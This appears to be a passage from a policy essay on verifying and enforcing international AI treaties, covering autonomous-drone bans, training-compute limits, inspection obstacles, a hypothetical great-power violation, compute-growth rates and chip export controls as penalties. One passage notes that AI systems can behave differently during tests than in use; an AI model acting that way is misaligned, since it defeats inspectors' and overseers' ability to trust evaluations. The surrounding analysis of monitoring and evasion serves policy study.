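| Data centres | The building is visible, but its work is not | Deeply, though the largest sites are few | Chips, workloads and training records |

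Drones do not clearly pass or fail the first test. A large armed drone is plainly military, so it passes if the test is whether the aircraft has a civilian purpose. But a ban on autonomous weapons would also require inspectors to distinguish prohibited military drones from permitted ones, and the two can look identical. START inspectors could count a missile's warheads by examining it up close, but two drones may differ only while a program is running.

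Data centres look almost as difficult as biological laboratories on both tests, but they differ in size, which the tests do not measure directly. Banned biological work could fit in a closet. The largest training runs need buildings, power lines and thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, so inspectors would at least know where to start. That advantage will disappear if training methods improve enough to fit dangerous work into an ordinary server room.

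The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that inspections can be possible even after a poor result on both tests. Chemical plants are part of ordinary industry and some can make weapons, yet governments agreed to let inspectors into them. One reason may be that the convention lists particular chemicals, which a laboratory can identify in a sample without learning the whole manufacturing process. Monitoring AI training would require a similar measurement that reveals a prohibited run and little else, which Shavit's fingerprints are meant to provide.

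Governments could also make military use easier to distinguish from civilian use by requiring armed forces to train their models in separate, declared data centres. Inspectors would then not have to enter buildings that also serve banks and hospitals. Military planners would probably object that a declared centre gives an enemy an obvious target.

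## Which enforcement problems would carry over to AI weapons

Even with perfect inspections, governments would still have to decide how to respond to a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compared five existing security regimes for lessons about AI but left the response to confirmed violations for future work. Older treaties offer some guidance, because much of what delayed penalties for Germany, North Korea or Iran had little to do with the type of weapon.

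The table compares two possible AI treaties, a ban on autonomous weapons and a limit on training compute, with the existing nuclear and chemical treaties. The entries are judgements because neither AI treaty exists yet.

| Obstacle | Ban on autonomous weapons | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Worse | About the same |
| Deception | Worse | Milder, for now |
| Reporting | Worse | Milder |
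| Secret evidence | About the same | Slightly milder |
| Referral | Worse | Worse |
| Punishment | About the same | Worse, except against states that import their chips |

### The obstacles one by one

Inspectors would find it harder to get access to autonomous weapons than to missiles or reactors. They would need to see the software, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject that as much too intrusive. Data centres look more like nuclear plants when it comes to access. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declaring the location of a data centre should not be harder.

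The monitoring data could be more sensitive than the location. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a loop that could undermine an agreement between the United States and China. The monitored state fears what its rival could infer from the data, now or later with better AI, so it supplies less. The rival then becomes less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the monitored state more fearful.

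An AI inspectorate might also struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

A small piece of banned software is easier to hide than a secret factory, which needs equipment, electricity and workers who may talk. Only a handful of people might know about a change to a drone's code. AI systems can also behave differently during tests, so a clean test would reassure inspectors less than a clean chemical sample. Large training runs are harder to hide because they need thousands of chips and scarce experts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of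 thousands of people have the skills for the research it would restrict, which is few enough for interviews to be useful.

Reports on autonomous weapons would probably be vaguer than the IAEA's reports on undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA had no agreed definition of non-compliance, but it could measure plutonium in grams, whereas no instrument measures human control. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Turkey's defence industry chief denied this use of the drone but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Three years after the report, Altmann wrote only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya.

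A compute limit is easier to report on because it is a number. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². Inspectors could still have trouble identifying who is responsible for a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss cases in which it might be a cloud company, its customer or the government. Training compute is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Daley points out that models can gain new abilities by spending more computation on each answer, without a new training run, so a state could respect the limit and still get the capability it was meant to prevent.

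Governments that accuse others of fielding autonomous weapons would face much the same choice about whether to publish secret evidence as Washington did over Russia's 9M729 missile. The best evidence might be an intercepted message or a stolen copy of the software. Publishing it would show the violator what to change, and software is quicker to change than a missile. But an army can hand a captured drone to a neutral laboratory without exposing a spy, and Kallenborn observes that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many. If a captured drone has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that it acted alone, though encryption or a self-destruct function may leave little to examine. Commercial satellite photographs and trade records, which governments can share freely, could provide part of the evidence about training runs.

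Referring violations to the Security Council would work less well for AI weapons, mainly because the likely violators include states with a veto. The United States, China and Russia are among the states best placed to build AI weapons, and all three have a veto, which Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran did not. Altmann counts around 40 countries with armed drones, most of which have no veto. A case against one of those would depend, as Syria's did, on whether a permanent member protected it.

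Other states could at least match a breach of a ban on autonomous weapons more easily than a breach of the ban on biological weapons, since their armies own similar drones and could add the forbidden function within weeks or months. Matching the breach quickly reduces what the cheater gains, but it is the restorative measure that Iklé considered too weak, and it leaves everyone with the weapons the treaty was meant to prevent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar outcome for agreements that use AI chips only to verify compliance. If a state broke the rules, the others would retaliate by other means and would probably stop complying themselves.

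### A software update by a great power

A hypothetical case shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose a treaty goes well beyond the December 2025 draft. Members declare their armed drones, an inspectorate checks them, and a council of members can find a state in non-compliance by a two-thirds vote. Members must also keep a sealed record of every attack, as Altmann proposes, and hand it over to the inspectorate on request. A permanent member of the Security Council, at war with a neighbour, sends its 10,000 drones an update that lets them select and attack vehicles without an operator. The months below are invented.

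1. Declaration. The state has declared all 10,000 drones, and the number is still correct after the update.
2. Monitoring. Satellites show the same aircraft at the same bases, so nothing looks wrong.
3. Suspicion, month 2. The neighbour reports drones that react faster than a person could and attack in groups too large for the known number of operators. The accused state replies that operators approved every attack and that the groups were following programmed routes.
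4. Inspection, month 5. Inspectors visit a base under managed access. The drones they examine need an operator's command to attack. This says little about what the drones did three months earlier. If the treaty relied on visits to bases, the case would stop here.
5. Finding, month 9. The inspectorate asks for the records of 50 attacks. The state supplies 30 and withholds the rest as military secrets. The council can treat this refusal as a breach in itself, as the IAEA Board did with North Korea. But two-thirds of its members must be willing to accuse a great power, and many of them trade with it or depend on it for security. This is the second place where the case could stop.
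6. Referral, month 10. The council reports the case to the Security Council, and the accused state vetoes a resolution on sanctions. For binding penalties, the case stops here.
7. Penalty. A few governments impose sanctions of their own. Others start to put the same function on their drones.
8. Return to compliance. The war ends and the state announces that it has removed the function. Inspectors can confirm this for the drones they examine on the day they examine them, but not for the future.

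Under the actual draft, which has no inspectorate, the case would end at the third step. The records rule is the most useful part of the imagined treaty because it replaces a question nobody outside the state can answer, who chose the target, with one that has a clear answer, whether the state handed over the record. The rule works only if the state has agreed beforehand that a missing record counts as a breach. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation.

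A case against a smaller state with no protector would get past the second stopping place more easily, and the state would have no veto at the third, so binding sanctions would be possible. But the state might have won its war by then, because Altmann's scheme releases the records only after they have lost their military value, which could take months, perhaps a year. Without that delay, armies would probably refuse to keep such records for outsiders.

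### What a three-year delay could mean

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, a delay of d months would multiply the time horizon by

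2^(d ÷ 3.6)

The table applies this to delays from earlier cases.

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback on Iran, from notice to sanctions | 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| North Korea, from the request for a special inspection to the finding | 51 days | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Iran, from the second finding to the referral | 15 months | 4.2 | 18 |
| Iran, from the first evidence to the first referral | 3 years | 10 | about 1,000 |
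| Krasnoyarsk radar, from discovery to the promise to dismantle it | 6 years | 20 | about 1 million |

The table illustrates how quickly a delay can compound. It is not a forecast, because no test could measure a time horizon as long as the last row implies. The longest that Kinniment and colleagues report for public models is about 27 hours, and a million times that would be about 14,000 years of full-time work.

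The thousandfold figure for three years is also sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. This supports the trend, but a 10% change in either direction would put the three-year increase anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold.

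A time horizon a thousand times longer doesn't make a model a thousand times better. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons estimated from tests can also be much longer than those in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's.

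The biggest reason for caution is that METR tests AI on software work, not weapons. A drone that hunts tanks also depends on its camera, battery and resistance to jamming, and the performance of these doesn't double every few months. Some military uses, such as finding flaws in an enemy's computer systems, are closer to what METR measures.

A slower trend may matter more for enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days could be done three years later with about 1,200 chips over the same period, and its power draw would fall from 45 megawatts to less than 2. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone accounted for about two years of such progress.

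As the resources needed to build an AI weapon fall, more actors can break a limit and each violation becomes harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a given control stops working. Chemical treaties have this problem to a lesser degree, because the lethal dose of sarin doesn't change from year to year. If governments spend three years arguing about a finding on AI weapons, their inspectors might no longer be able to check whether the violator has stopped.

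A late penalty may also fail to undo the gain from a violation, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. The Soviet Union could not use the Krasnoyarsk radar after dismantling it unfinished, and Libya could not enrich uranium with centrifuge parts it had shipped abroad. But a government that closes an illegal data centre and deletes the model in front of inspectors may have another copy elsewhere. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it. Iraq had the same difficulty proving that it had destroyed its weapons, but it could have avoided this by letting inspectors watch.

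### Proposals for enforcing an AI treaty

Daley concludes that banned training runs have to be detected while they are under way. If inspectors discover a run only after someone has copied the finished model, he writes, the treaty provides "information, not a warning". His reference case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Chips or data centres would report on each run as it happened, and a fast procedure would deal with challenges. The two governments would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be, starting with mild ones such as extra inspections or suspended access to each other's markets.

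If this worked, it would address the delay more directly than any earlier arrangement. If a 90-day run is discovered on day 30, the violator does not yet have a finished model, so even a modest penalty could deprive it of most of its gain. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in a similar way, by requesting clarification and then temporarily pausing the computers in question. A pause is easier to justify than sanctions when the facts are uncertain, because governments can reverse it.

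The leading country may not want such a treaty. Daley acknowledges that if a lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the state that is ahead has no reason to give its rival a warning. Mild consequences would not stop it either, since losing some market access matters little compared with a decisive lead. The two governments would also have to keep to the consequences they had agreed on, but in 1987 the Reagan administration dropped its own condition on new treaties within months.

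Andersson Sundén and colleagues focus on how inspections are triggered. No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they want an AI treaty to start inspections without any government having to make an accusation. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and an unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection. They attribute the lack of challenge inspections to powerful states protecting violators. That can be only part of the explanation, because no government has demanded an inspection of an unprotected state either.

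Automatic triggers would still remove a deterrent to starting a case, since no government would have to reveal its intelligence or risk retaliation. They could also make inspections less insulting. But they would produce false alarms. If the network watched 500 data centres and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, there would be about 60 needless inspections a year. States would soon press for a less sensitive trigger, and Lippitz and Strait's reasoning suggests that frequent false accusations would weaken the incentive to comply. Even a correct alarm would only start an inspection, and a council of governments would still have to decide whether there had been a violation. The network might also miss an update to a drone fleet if the update didn't change any data centre's electricity use.

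Some people think a ban is worth having even without inspectors. Wan and colleagues take as their model the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After talks on these weapons stalled in the CCW, a group of states began separate negotiations in 2007, known as the Oslo Process, with a shared goal, a two-year deadline, majority voting and a role for campaign groups. By Wan and colleagues' count, 111 states have signed the resulting treaty. They argue that using cluster munitions now harms a government's reputation in a way it did not before.

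Wan and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that the United States, Russia and China did not sign the treaty, and that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly. Autonomous weapons pose a further problem, because a violation can damage a government's reputation only if others believe it took place. Cluster munitions leave unexploded bombs on the ground that show they were used, but an attack by an autonomous drone may look just like one by a piloted drone.

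An agreement without inspections could still be a first step. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one, and that these strong systems have had no known major failures, though some failures may have gone unnoticed. But a weak system can also stay weak, as the Biological Weapons Convention has for half a century.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all arms control agreements on AI. They argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts and officials would make the United States comply, so the treaty would limit only the United States. They cite Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union as precedents. They also regard effective verification as nearly impossible because the same model can be used for legal work and for a cyberattack.

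Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strongest for small software changes, which would leave inspectors little evidence. It is weaker for the largest training runs, which are harder to hide. The historical precedents are also more mixed than they suggest. The United States exceeded the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty with two aircraft carriers, and the Soviet Union demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar and destroyed its intermediate-range missiles. If China is as likely to cheat as Dodge and Hochberg believe, American leaders might learn more from limited inspections than from none, though they would still have to decide how to respond to the findings.

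### Chip supply as a penalty

In place of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. A treaty could also use dependence on these imports to penalize violators. The governments that control exports of the most advanced chips could cut off a violator without a Security Council vote.

The idea has some precedent. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA suspended its aid to North Korea in 1994. But North Korea could build a bomb without that aid, whereas a country with no chip industry cannot train a large model without imported chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, would let members sell chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to outsiders. Countries would then have a reason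 to join, and members could lose access to chips if they broke the treaty. Scher and colleagues would go further and let the treaty's governing council require a violator to give up AI hardware.

A more radical option is to build the penalty into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that governments could revoke a violator's licence to use its chips, or that chips could deactivate themselves after exceeding a limit. No earlier treaty had a penalty that could take effect within hours and reach equipment already inside the violator's territory. Buyers would be wary of such chips for the same reason. In July 2025 a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over claims, which Nvidia denied, that its H20 chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that customers who associate American chips with built-in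 enforcement may turn to other suppliers. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would reassure buyers but could again let one party veto enforcement.

Without a way to switch chips off, an export ban affects only future purchases. American controls on China show how incomplete such a ban can be. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department clarified that sales of advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad require a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) infers that American firms may have made such sales for more than a year, and notes that buyers may keep running chips they already have. Dodge and Hochberg describe similar leaks, including a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips.

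Suppliers can also relax their own controls. A rule of 13 January 2026 moved American exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the decision to sell H200s to China helps Chinese companies in the short term and does not appear to weaken China's effort to build its own chips. The United States thus loosened its control over a rival's supply, apparently without gaining the long-term dependence it wanted. Enforcement again conflicts with the supplier's other goals, because the supplier loses sales whenever it imposes the penalty.

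The advantage will probably not last. Dodge and Hochberg estimate its half-life at five to ten years, though they acknowledge that an AI model largely wrote that part of their article. If the estimate is roughly right, a three-year delay between violation and penalty would reduce the leverage by a fifth to a third.

Withholding chips would do little against the great power in the hypothetical case. The United States controls much of the supply chain, China is building its own, and a drone that recognises vehicles needs few advanced chips. The penalty would work best on a state that wants to train large models and has no chip industry. Even if such a state had a protector on the Security Council, as Syria did, the countries that make the chips could still punish it, provided they agreed to do so and the protector could not supply chips itself.
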